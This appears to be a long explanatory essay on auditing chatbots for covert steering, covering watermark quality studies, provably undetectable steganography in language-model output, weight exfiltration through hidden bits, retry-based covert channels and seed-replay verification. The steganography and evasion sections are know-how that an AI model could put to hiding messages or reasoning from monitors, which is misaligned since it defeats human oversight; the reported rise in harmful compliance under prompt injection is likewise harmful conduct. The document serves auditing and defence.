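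In September 2025, ChatGPT switched models during some conversations. Users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some replies on emotional subjects had a different tone, and a few found the name of another model in the data that the website sent to their browsers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing a system that sent individual sensitive messages to a different model, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. OpenAI had announced such a plan at the start of the month, but users got no clear notice when the switch happened mid-conversation. Comparing GPT-4o's answers on cooking or coding would not have revealed the switch, because the system rerouted sensitive messages.

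Advertising is harder to judge from the outside. In December 2025, a ChatGPT user posted a screenshot of the chatbot suggesting that they connect Peloton's exercise app, in a conversation unrelated to exercise. OpenAI replied that nobody had paid for the suggestion, but conceded that it felt like an ad and turned such suggestions off. When OpenAI began testing labelled ads in February 2026, it promised that they would not influence the answers. An auditor could test that promise by sending the same shopping questions from accounts that see ads and from paid accounts that don't, then comparing how often the answers name the advertisers.

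Readers can't be relied on to notice steered outputs. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised product placements into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to spot the ads and gave higher ratings to the answers with unlabelled ads. Once they learned about the ads, they called the practice manipulative.

None of these cases shows a provider secretly selling its recommendations. They are also a biased sample, because people discovered them through irrelevant replies, visible reasoning and stray technical data, and a two-point tilt towards one brand would produce none of these signs.

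### Whether covert steering changes minds

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how steered outputs affect readers in an experiment with 3,160 participants. One chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

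This is good news about one kind of steering. Much of the gap may come from the amount of exposure, because an open debate is entirely about the issue, while most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. The result is weaker evidence about purchases, where the user has asked for a recommendation and may follow it the same day.

It also suggests that auditors should measure outputs rather than people's opinions. By the arithmetic above, finding a 1-point change in a yes-or-no opinion would take about 39,000 people per arm, whereas an auditor could see the chatbot's arguments by reading a few dozen transcripts on the right topic.

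### Does the watermark itself change the content?

A watermark could bias content even if nobody intends it to. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the technology writer Gruber (2026) objects that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing; "leaping at a chance", for example, differs slightly from "jumping at an opportunity". Gruber accepts that a model has to give up some quality for speed and lower cost, because users benefit from both, but wants it to choose the best available word at every step and never choose a word to plant clues about the text's origin.

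Anthropic had set out its position two days earlier, comparing the watermark to a game of Monopoly in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as random as before and the game is no worse, but someone who knows pi can later work out what happened.

Gruber is right about synonyms, but the complaint also applies to unmarked models. In the weather sentence, a random number makes an unmarked model write "overcast" a quarter of the time, whether or not it is the best word. A distortion-free watermark replaces that arbitrary choice with another. Gruber describes the method as red-green lists, and the objection is stronger against those because they push the model towards less probable words.

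Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses and found practically no difference in users' ratings. This supports Anthropic's side, but less than the comparison's size suggests. Nemecek and colleagues note that it covered only the non-distorting configuration, for which equal quality follows from the mathematics. The comparison was therefore largely a check that the software worked. *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on auditing compliance with the AI Act, also cautions that a confidence interval for an average guarantees nothing about the next individual text. Thumbs-up ratings also miss errors that users don't notice.

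Readers evidently can't pick out text watermarked with SynthID-Text by its style. Goedecke's *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* reports an informal quiz of ten questions with three answers each, one of them watermarked. Guessing gives an average score of 3.33. The first 278 participants averaged 3.92, but only because the watermarked answer was option A in six of the ten questions and some people clicked A throughout. After the answers were reshuffled, the average over about 4,700 responses was 3.44, still too far above 3.33 to be luck. Goedecke attributes the excess to the same habit. Clicking A throughout now gave a score of 4, so about one participant in six would have had to do it. This is believable because the share of first-round participants who scored exactly 6 was about 13 percentage points higher than guessing would produce.

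### Measured effects on prose and code

Nemecek and colleagues ran the most careful of the quality tests on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated three answers to each of 500 prompts: one with SynthID-Text, one without it but with the same random seed (the number that starts the random draws), and one unmarked with a different seed. Any two runs of a model differ, so they used the third answer to check whether the watermark changes the text more than a new seed does. They decided in advance how much difference they would tolerate.

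| Measure | Gemma | Llama | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose: change in perplexity | −0.3% | −0.3% | ±5% |
| Prose: same, for a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% | |
| Prose: how often a judge model preferred the marked answer | 50.1% | 51.5% | 45–55% |
| Code: programs that passed their tests, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% | |
| Code: same, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% | within 5 points |

Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts a text, so clumsy word choices would raise it. On prose, the watermark changed perplexity no more than a new random seed did. On code, the watermark did not affect Gemma's score but lowered Llama's by 3.1 points. The confidence interval for that loss excludes zero and extends slightly past the 5-point tolerance, so by the researchers' own rule, they had not shown that Llama's code was as good with the watermark as without it. Users had exaggerated the problem with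 code, but their complaints had some basis for Llama.

In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested watermarks for a kind of damage that perplexity misses. They gave models a passage containing the answer to a question, counted the answers that changed from right to wrong with a watermark, and subtracted those that changed from wrong to right. Accuracy fell with all six methods tested, including a version of SynthID, and accuracy on dates and numbers fell most with the red-green list.

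The paper describes two ways a watermark can cause factual errors. It may directly favour a wrong token, or it may change harmless words earlier in the sentence. In the paper's example of the second, "meeting" becomes "session", the model then gives less weight to the relevant passage, and "May 12" comes out as "May 21". When the watermark was switched off for the factual tokens to isolate this second effect, the model's attention to the passage still dropped as the mark in the preceding words became stronger. Protecting the factual tokens and restoring the lost attention removed about 90% of the added errors.

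These results look more worrying than those of Nemecek and colleagues, but the signals may not have been equally strong. Ye and colleagues report the 90% improvement for watermarks that a detector finds nine times in ten, and the losses generally grew as watermarks became easier to detect. The watermark in the prose test was much weaker, and the detector found it in 39% of 200-token passages.

If a watermark is distortion-free for complete responses, it cannot change the share of correct responses averaged over keys, so any answers that get worse are balanced by as many that get better. A consistent loss must therefore come from the particular keys used, from chance, or from software that fails to make the watermark distortion-free. Repeating the experiments with a dozen new keys would help to distinguish these causes, both for this loss and for Llama's 3.1-point difference.

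### The report about weakened guardrails

Hale (2026) reported in TechRadar on 18 September, in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, that watermarking could make models less secure. The findings match those in *The Provenance Tax*, a research post that Andrea Siposova published a day earlier on the website of Lasso Security, a company that sells security for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by calling other software).

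Lasso ran open models with and without SynthID-Text in its non-distorting configuration, using the same inputs and seeds. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Lasso* that, on a standard test of whether a model calls the right tool with the right arguments, six of seven models scored lower with the watermark. If the watermark had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least six of the seven would fall about 6% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of an effect.

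The effect on refusals was larger. *Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026) reports results under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. For Gemma-3-27b, the share of cases in which the marked and unmarked runs disagreed rose from 6.0% to 23.5%, and compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 points. Two unmarked runs with different seeds also disagree, so disagreement alone proves little. The net rise in compliance is the figure that matters, though 12.5 points is the largest of several results.

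Lasso Security acknowledges that the effect depends on the model and the key, which fits the mathematics. This isn't entirely reassuring, because a provider may use the same key for every customer. Whether a model refuses often depends on the first word or two of its answer. If the software uses the same context at the start of every answer, a given key will always favour the same words there, such as "Sorry" with one key or "Sure" with another.

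None of these experiments used Claude or Gemini as deployed. Desyatirikov collected before-and-after data on two Claude models, but the data cover their choice of fruit, not refusals or accuracy. A provider could run the refusal test with several candidate keys before release and discard any that weakened refusals. Outsiders can run the refusal test themselves on the OpenAI models that let customers switch the watermark on and off.

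## Signals that no test on outputs can find

An audit of outputs looks for differences, such as words that a key makes more likely, answers that differ between accounts, or answers that favour one brand. Cryptographers have proved that a provider can hide a message in its output without creating any difference that a feasible test could find. A clean audit therefore can't prove that nothing is hidden. But the proofs depend on assumptions, and SynthID-Text doesn't meet all of them.

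### The prisoners and the warden

Steganography is the practice of hiding the existence of a message. In its standard puzzle, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983, two prisoners named Alice and Bob plan an escape by letter. The warden, Ward, reads everything they write and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds any sign of a code.

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines the puzzle mathematically. Ward may first study as many ordinary letters as he likes. He then chooses messages and receives letters from a source that either hides those messages or writes normally. His advantage is the difference between how often he raises the alarm when the letters hide messages and how often he does so when they don't. A warden who guesses has an advantage of zero. The system is secure if no warden with limited time can do noticeably better than guessing.

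Alice needs a key that she shares with Bob and a way to sample the innocent letters she might have written next. She uses a pseudorandom function with the key to choose which sample to send. If the function were truly random, it would favour no letter for its content, so her letters would have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones. Ward can therefore tell her letters from ordinary ones only if he can distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one. The theorem limits his advantage to the best anyone could achieve at distinguishing the two functions with slightly more time.

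The theorem requires some freedom of choice, so no possible next letter may have a probability of half or more. It also requires perfect sampling, which Hopper and colleagues called the weakest point of their constructions in 2002. A language model can write the same email ten times independently, whereas a person's earlier attempts would influence the later ones. The model's provider also knows the exact probability of every token, so it meets the sampling requirement almost perfectly.

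In the journal version, Hopper and colleagues also prove that secure steganography requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Together, the two results mean that someone who can sample ordinary messages can securely hide other messages in them if and only if such functions exist. Much of modern cryptography also depends on these functions, so a test that could expose every hidden message would break it too.

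### A watermark that only the key reveals

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, applied this kind of guarantee to watermarks. In their definition, a tester can query the original, unmarked model and a second system, which is either the same model or the watermarked version. The tester may send any prompts and choose each one after reading the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

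|P(tester reports a mark, marked system) − P(tester reports a mark, unmarked system)|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length λ, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power.

This tester has far better resources than Desyatirikov had when auditing Claude. The tester knows how the watermark works, has a perfect control in the same model without the watermark, and lacks only the key.

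Like Aaronson's scheme, the watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and takes its random numbers from a pseudorandom function. The function always returns the same number for the same input, so each response needs a new input, which the detector must recover from the text alone. If the input were a counter, the detector would have to try every possible count, and a label written into the text would be visible.

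In Christ and colleagues' scheme, the software writes the opening of the response with ordinary random numbers and adds up how improbable its choices are. A token with probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits, so "overcast" in the weather sentence adds 2. When the total reaches λ bits, the software turns on the watermark. For each later choice, the function's input is the opening text and the position of that choice. The detector tries every point where the watermark could have started.

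The wait makes repeated inputs unlikely. An opening with at least λ bits has a probability of at most 2^(−λ), so response number t repeats an earlier opening with probability at most (t − 1) × 2^(−λ). With λ = 128, the chance of any repeat in a trillion responses is below 2 in 10¹⁵. If the software waited for only 10 bits, openings could begin to repeat after a few dozen responses.

The proof then takes four steps:

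1. Imagine replacing the pseudorandom function with a truly random one, which gives an independent random number for every new input.
2. If no opening repeats, every input is new. The software then draws each token with a fresh random number, exactly as the unmarked model does.
3. A tester can therefore gain an advantage against this imaginary version only when an opening repeats, which almost never happens.
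4. Suppose that some efficient tester has a noticeable advantage against the real watermark. That tester reacts differently to the pseudorandom function and to the random one, so anyone could use it as a program for telling them apart. A secure pseudorandom function rules out such a program.

The same result implies that comparing two accounts won't reveal the signal. If each account has its own key, each account's output is indistinguishable from the unmarked model's. If a tester has an advantage of at most one in a billion in telling either account's output from the unmarked model's, the tester has an advantage of at most two in a billion in telling the two accounts apart.

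An undetectable watermark can carry information out, but it can't noticeably slant the answers to prompts a tester could find. The definition of undetectability covers everything an efficient program can measure, including how often the answers name laptop brand A. If a hidden signal noticeably changed that share on those prompts, counting the answers would expose it. A bias triggered only by a secret phrase could still escape detection. Christ and colleagues mention earlier work that used cryptography to put undetectable backdoors into neural networks.

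### How much a response can hide

*Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extended the watermark from a yes-or-no mark to an arbitrary message, with the same guarantee. The message could be the user's name, the time or the prompt. In Zamir's example, a student uses Meta's Llama 2 to write an email asking a professor for an easier exam, and intends to send it anonymously. About 150 words of the email hide ten bits that encode the student's initials, "OZ".

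Entropy sets the upper limit. The recipient must be able to work out the message from the text, so the text can't carry more bits of message than it has bits of choice. If the marked text has to look like the model's ordinary output, its only choices are the ones the model would have made anyway. With an illustrative 0.5 bits per token, 500 tokens can hide at most

500 × 0.5 = 250 bits

The response therefore has room for eight copies of a 31-bit account number, and in principle 62 tokens are enough for one copy. Hiding the conversation itself is harder, because 250 bits hold only about 30 characters of plain text at the usual eight bits per character.

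Real schemes fall short of the limit because the recipient doesn't know the prompt and so can't tell which choices were open. Zamir measured how many bits of a message survived in responses from GPT-2, an old and small model, averaging 100 runs at each length:

| Response length in tokens | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bits recovered | 4.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 14.8 | 17.9 |

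At that rate, an account number would take about 175 tokens. At the rate of the Llama 2 email, it would take nearly 500 words, and Zamir notes that this model's output has relatively low entropy. The GPT-2 measurements come from a simpler version that is undetectable for one response only. The full version needs λ bits of entropy before it can start, then uses more of the text to show the recipient where the message begins. But Zamir made little attempt to increase the capacity and expects others could improve it significantly.

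Ordinary sampling software may already have enough room for a hidden signal. In *Steganography Without Modification*, Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) recovered the 32-bit random seed used for sampling from about 300 tokens of normally sampled text when they knew the prompt.

### Where the guarantee stops

**Computing power** is the first limit on what a tester can find. Christ and colleagues prove that a tester with unlimited time could detect any useful watermark from a modest number of responses. The tester collects responses from each of the two systems, then tries every possible key to find one that fits the second set but not the first. This takes 10K/ε² responses from each system, where K is the key length in bits and ε is the share of marked responses that the watermark's detector detects. For a 128-bit key and a share of one half, that is 5,120 from each.

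An auditor could buy enough responses but could not complete the search for the key, because trying 2¹²⁸ keys at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. The guarantee therefore assumes that no faster method exists. Nobody has proved that secure pseudorandom functions exist, and confidence in them comes from decades of failed attacks. Keeping old outputs is still useful, because a leaked key or a flaw in the function could let an auditor detect any marks in them years later.

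Low entropy also limits what a provider can hide. Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme marks a noticeable share of responses containing t bits of entropy or less, a tester can expose it with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. There are at most 2^t such responses to any prompt, so the tester can measure how often each one appears. This is practical for t = 10, which means tracking about a thousand responses, but impractical for t = 128.

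In presence tests, the tester exploits this weakness by asking the model to name a single fruit. An undetectable watermark must leave such answers unmarked. With λ = 128 and 0.5 bits of entropy per token, it would leave the first 256 tokens (about 190 words) of every response unmarked. A provider therefore can't put an identifier in every short reply and also guarantee that the watermark is undetectable.

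Christ and colleagues show that the same weakness lets users remove any undetectable watermark if the service lets them supply the beginning of an answer. The user requests one token, adds it to the text and requests the next, so a 500-token answer takes 500 requests. This removes the mark because no single token has enough entropy to carry it without making it detectable. But the paper's definition of undetectability treats each request separately, so a provider that recognised the requests as parts of one answer might be able to preserve the mark.

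The definition doesn't cover **information from outside the text** either. The tester sees prompts and responses, but not response times or bills, and can't run the provider's detector. Anyone who can run the detector can find the mark.

People who can read a hidden message may reveal that it exists by acting on it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much more a suspected recipient gains from a text than an equally capable reader without the key. Its experiments concern hidden reasoning in language models. For a watermark that identifies users, the equivalent evidence might be that a provider repeatedly suspends the accounts used to write anonymous posts, even when it has deleted the conversations.

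### Why distortion-free watermarks fail these tests

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes distortion-freeness as the single-query version of undetectability. A provider can therefore correctly call a watermark distortion-free even if an auditor can find it with a few thousand prompts.

The difference comes from repeated inputs. If the context contains ℓ random bits, repeats begin after about 2^(ℓ/2) samples. SynthID-Text's four tokens of context contain 2 bits at 0.5 bits per token, or 7 bits if every token is as random as the one in the weather sentence. With 7 bits, repeats begin after about 11 samples, compared with 18 billion billion for 128 bits. An auditor who makes the model copy "3333" before naming a fruit gets repeats immediately, because the prompt fixes the context.

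A longer context would repeat less often, but editing would then destroy more of the evidence. If someone changes 1% of a text's tokens at random, about 95% of SynthID-Text's evidence survives. In the basic scheme of Christ and colleagues, detection depends on the exact opening, and a 256-token opening has a 0.99²⁵⁶ chance of surviving such editing, or less than 8%. They also describe a version that restarts within a response so that the detector can work on an excerpt, but the excerpt must still contain a long unbroken passage.

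The scheme also needs more text for detection than a practical watermark would. The proof sets the detector's threshold at λ standard deviations (128 in this example) above the average for unmarked text, whereas Kirchenbauer and colleagues use four. A provider could lower the threshold and accept a few false positives without making the watermark easier for outsiders to find, but shortening the opening would weaken the guarantee.

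### Codes that look like coin tosses

Christ and Gunn found a way, at least in theory, to make a signal both undetectable and resistant to editing. The redundancy in an error-correcting code normally creates a pattern that anyone can see, but in a pseudorandom code, seeing it requires a key. The provider uses a new codeword as the random numbers for each response, or each part of a long one, so it doesn't have to reuse a context.

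The detector's key is a list of small groups of positions in the codeword. In an unedited codeword, the bits in each group nearly always add up to an even number. In random text, the sum is even half the time. After editing, the sums are still even slightly more than half the time, and the detector combines this evidence across many groups. An outsider doesn't know which positions belong together.

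The size of the groups matters. Take a codeword with 1,000 positions and 990 groups, and suppose that errors flip 20% of the bits:

| Positions per group | Groups an outsider must search | Even sums after the errors | Detector's average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 166 million | 60.8% | 6.8 |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 50.3% | 0.2 |

With groups of three, the provider can detect the signal, but an outsider can also find it by search, since a computer can check 166 million groups against a thousand responses in minutes. Groups of ten make the simple search infeasible, but they also make detection impractical, because reaching a z-score of 4 would take about 440,000 groups and a codeword of similar length. Christ and Gunn let the group size grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length, so that for long enough texts the provider can detect the signal and outsiders can't. Their theorem doesn't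 guarantee both for a page of prose.

For sufficiently long text with enough entropy, the watermark survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half. It also survives random deletions if the text doesn't repeat words too often. Surviving deletions matters because of the emoji attack, in which a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis, which breaks up the contexts that other watermarks depend on. Providers can adapt those watermarks to handle emojis at regular intervals, but Christ and Gunn know of no such fix if the model inserts them at random.

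The proof needs a stronger assumption about the difficulty of a problem called learning parity with noise. The problem starts with a long list of sums, each of which adds some bits of a secret number and records only whether the total is odd or even. Ordinary algebra can recover the secret from correct answers, but if a fixed share of the answers are flipped at random, no known efficient method can tell them from coin tosses. One version of the proof assumes that the problem resists even attacks much slower than those usually counted as efficient. The other assumes only that it resists efficient attacks, but adds a second, less established assumption.

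An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the second assumption was false for the settings in an earlier draft, so Christ and Gunn had to change them. The correction didn't affect their other proof. More recent research, including *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026), still builds on the first problem.

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that a robust, undetectable watermark can always supply a pseudorandom code, so no one can build such a watermark without also building a code. The paper also cites a working watermark of this kind for image models. Text is harder. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) present a practical design, which they test on two language models, and a separate theoretical design with a formal guarantee of undetectability.

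A provider that wants the public to recognise AI text even after editing therefore has good reason to choose a detectable watermark. A provider that wants to secretly identify users has less need for a watermark that survives editing, because many people copy answers without editing them.

### The same problem in encryption software

Cryptographers face a similar problem with software they can't inspect. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) studies what happens if an agency secretly replaces an encryption program with its own version. Many programs begin each encrypted message with an unencrypted random number, often 128 bits long. The replacement can send an encrypted copy of the user's secret key instead. The agency can decrypt it, but to everyone else it looks like a random number.

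If an agency secretly replaces an encryption program with its own version, the user sees nothing wrong, because every message still decrypts correctly. Even a tester who knows the user's key can't detect the substitution without the agency's key. Bellare and colleagues write that the program's outward behaviour "will never reveal if uniform random bits were used". They also describe a more general attack that slightly biases the encrypted messages. It works on most common schemes that use fresh randomness and keep no record of earlier messages. They had no evidence that any agency was using these attacks.

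The known defence is to remove the program's choice of encrypted version. Bellare and colleagues design schemes whose program uses no fresh random numbers and keeps track of its place in the conversation. For a given key, message and place, only one encrypted version decrypts correctly. A substitute program must either produce that version, which leaves no room for a hidden message, or produce something the recipient can't decrypt.

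This protects only the encrypted messages. A substitute program could still leak the key through tiny delays, or through random numbers elsewhere in the connection. In *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* (2015), Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering also argue that the original analysis assumes a severely restricted attacker, and that relaxing this assumption even slightly matters a great deal. Colombo and Vizár extend the theory to attackers who combine a substitute program with stolen keys in *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration* (2025).

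A provider could remove the choice in the same way by having its language model always write the most likely token. The user would lose the variety that sampling provides, and couldn't easily check that the provider had followed the rule. The recipient of an encrypted message notices when it fails to decrypt, but a chatbot user without access to the model can't tell whether "grey" was more likely than the "overcast" they read. To keep the variety, the provider would have to commit to its random numbers in advance, so that someone with access to the model could repeat the sampling and check the result.

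## What a provider can prove about its sampling

A provider can hide a signal that no test on its outputs will find, but its software has to insert that signal. The provider can therefore offer evidence about how it generated an answer. The simplest evidence is a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the sampling. The strongest would be a mathematical proof of honest sampling that reveals neither the model nor the key.

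### Replaying an answer from its seed

Sampling software computes its random numbers from a seed. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, it should choose the same tokens every time. A replay check works like this:

1. The provider publishes a hash of its weights and settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any of the data changes.
2. The provider records the seed it used for each answer.
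3. A checker with the same weights recomputes the choice at every position and compares it with the answer.

The checker can compute the probabilities at every position in a single pass over the prompt and the finished answer. This is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating the answer again, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

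Many providers of open models use a program called vLLM to run them. For each candidate token, vLLM in effect adds a random amount, computed from the seed, to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. In the weather sentence, a seed might give these numbers (the totals are rounded after adding):

| Token | Log of probability | Random amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
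| grey | −0.69 | 0.09 | −0.61 |
| overcast | −1.39 | 2.25 | 0.86 |
| gloomy | −2.08 | 1.50 | −0.58 |
| damp | −2.08 | −0.19 | −2.27 |

The answer has to be "overcast". If the provider's text has "grey" instead, the checker finds a gap of 1.47 between the two totals, far more than rounding error could cause.

This is Aaronson's watermarking rule in another form. The random amounts in the table come from the same four numbers (0.4, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3) that made his rule pick "overcast". Here the checker knows the seed, whereas his key is secret. A provider that watermarked a text and then declared an unrelated seed would appear to have used the wrong seed. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) could reliably detect a wrong seed after about 100 to 500 tokens.

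Sparser interference is harder to detect. The same researchers simulated a fault that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random from the few most likely options, ignoring their probabilities. Averaging the gaps detected the fault on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-30B, the average did not detect the mildest version, which picked between the top two tokens, but a score that gave more weight to rare large gaps did.

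Some other checks compare numbers from inside the model instead of the tokens. They can show that the provider used the right weights, but not that it sampled honestly. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text it liked, run the real model over it and submit the resulting numbers.

### Why two honest machines can disagree

Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. A user's token probabilities can therefore shift very slightly depending on how many other people are using the service.

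This rarely changes a token. If one machine gives "grey" a probability of 50.0001% and another gives it 49.9999%, they disagree only when the random number falls in that gap. But after one token differs, the two answers continue from different texts. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 350 answers of 512 tokens each, first one at a time and then in changing batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference and almost none after it. A replay check avoids this divergence by always continuing from the provider's own tokens. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens matched.

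Engineers can remove the remaining differences by fixing the order of addition for every batch size, but this slows the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34% for SGLang, another serving program, compared with 61.5% for the first published version of the method. Gond and colleagues found that a single request for exact repeatability in a batch of 11 cut the whole server's output from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text at normal speed, rechecks short stretches using the fixed order of addition, and redoes those that don't match. More than half of requests needed no redoing.

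Exact replay works well on identical hardware. In *EigenAI* (2026), two servers with Nvidia H100 chips produced identical results in all 10,000 runs, but an older A100 chip gave slightly different numbers, so the checker needs the same type of chip as the provider. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) have worked on getting identical results when a model is split over different numbers of chips (*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training–Inference Mismatch*). vLLM has a repeatable mode, tested on large open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, but its documentation (*Batch Invariance*) still describes the feature as a beta.

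### What a replay check lets through

Rinberg and colleagues designed their replay system for a different danger, an intruder who takes over a company's servers and smuggles out the model's weights inside ordinary answers. One server logs every prompt, answer and seed. A second, isolated server replays a random sample of the answers. For each token, it estimates the probability that rounding alone would have led the sampler to choose it, and flags the token if that probability is too low.

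The number of tokens the check would accept at each position limits how much data an intruder can hide. A single acceptable token leaves no room for a message, and two leave room for one bit. Tests of this limit on four open models used 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B, the check left less than 0.5% of the capacity available for smuggling, with a false-positive rate below 1%. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

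That protects well against the theft of a model, but an account number needs only about 30 bits, compared with the 8 trillion in a terabyte. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that rounding leaves the choice of token open at about 2% of positions, usually between two tokens. This gives a hidden sender about 0.02 bits per token, so 31 bits would fit into roughly 1,550 tokens, or fewer if the provider searched for wordings with more open positions. Exact repeatability would remove that choice, so it is more valuable for detecting identifiers than for preventing theft.

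The paper also assumes that the provider is honest and the intruder is not. If the provider is the suspect, it must not control the log, the checking server or the choice of answers to check. Users would need signed receipts to confirm that the log contains the answers they received. Checking a sample is enough to catch widespread interference. If 1 in 100 answers carries a hidden message, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

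Replaying 1% of answers takes less than 1% of the computing power used to generate them all, so computing power is no obstacle. Access is harder, because the checker needs the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can replay an open model's answers if the host reveals its seeds and sampling code. For Claude or Gemini, the provider would have to give a trusted checker access to the weights.

A user can also check an open model without a seed by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. But a dishonest provider could behave well at that setting and cheat at all others.

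The most important assumption Rinberg and colleagues make is that the seed comes from trusted randomness, meaning that nobody at the provider can choose it, bias it or restart until a convenient result appears. Otherwise, a provider could use an account number as the seed, and the answer would still replay perfectly. Mächtle and colleagues showed that someone with the weights can often recover a 32-bit seed from 600 to 800 tokens of text without knowing the prompt.

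### A seed that neither side can choose

The provider and the user can create the seed together, in the way that two people can toss a fair coin over the telephone. Here is the exchange with numbers from 0 to 99:

1. The provider picks 37 at random and sends the user a commitment to it, which is a hash of 37 and a long random string.
2. The user picks 85 at random and sends it with the prompt.
3. The provider's software adds the numbers and keeps the last two digits. 37 + 85 = 122, which gives 22.
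4. The software uses 0.22 as its random number. In the weather sentence, sampled along a line, "grey" covers 0 to 0.5, so the next word is "grey".
5. The provider sends the answer and reveals 37 and the random string. The user recomputes the hash and the sum. A replay or one of the proofs below then confirms that 0.22 leads to "grey".

Suppose the provider wanted "overcast", which covers 0.5 to 0.75. With the user's 85, it would have needed a number from 65 to 89. But it had already committed to 37, and any other number would produce a different hash. Choosing a number strategically beforehand wouldn't help, because the user's random number makes all 100 results equally likely. Without the random string, the user could discover the provider's number by hashing all 100 possibilities. Real systems would use numbers of 128 bits or more and a hash instead of the sum, then compute the random number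 for every token from the resulting seed.

The user's number must arrive after the provider's commitment. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which uses the same idea to choose which parts of a computation to check, notes that a commitment prevents later changes but not an earlier search for a convenient commitment. A third party checking the exchange later also needs signed evidence of which message came first.

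A provider could defeat the scheme by retrying. Suppose its software uses a secret key to compute one bit from each finished answer. If the bit doesn't match the next bit of the user's account number, the software reports a server error or silently starts again with a new pair of numbers. This takes two attempts per answer on average, and 31 answers together encode the whole 31-bit account number. Every answer the user receives still passes the replay check. Hiding all 31 bits in one answer would take about two billion attempts, so the danger is a few retries spread over many answers.

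The remedy is to give each request one pair of numbers and reuse it after a failure, so that a retry produces the same answer. The provider could still refuse to answer, so frequent unexplained errors would be suspicious. It could also keep the numbers but change something else, such as by adding spaces to the hidden system prompt until it got a convenient answer. To prevent this, the provider has to commit to its system prompt and settings before it sees the user's number.

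*Sable* (2026), a system for proving which tokens a model generated, leaves the provider's number out of the seed and hashes only the user's random number, the commitment to the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings. This is simpler and stops the provider from choosing the seed, but a user who has the weights could search for a number that produces an embarrassing answer and then present that answer as typical. *Sable* also fixes when an answer must stop. Otherwise a server could hide eight bits in an answer by choosing which of 256 places to cut it short.

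The exchange adds a few hashes and a little extra data, which is trivial compared with the computation needed to run the model. vLLM already accepts a seed with each request, so a company that hosts open models could add the exchange without much new software.

### Hardware that reports what it runs

Replay leaves the weights with the checker. Attested hardware lets the provider keep them. The chip runs a program in a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and it reports on that program as follows:

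1. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash of its code. The program can add hashes of the weights, the system prompt and the watermark key as it loads them.
2. The user sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the user's number with a key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The user verifies the signature and compares the code's hash with that of source code that outside experts have examined.

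A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip started a particular program. If that program creates the seed inside the protected area, the provider can't choose it. The report doesn't show that the program is harmless, so the program's hash is of little use unless the provider publishes the source code and anyone can compile it into exactly the same program. The operator can also still restart the machine, which brings back the problem of retries. The user must also know that the answer came from the attested machine, which requires an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

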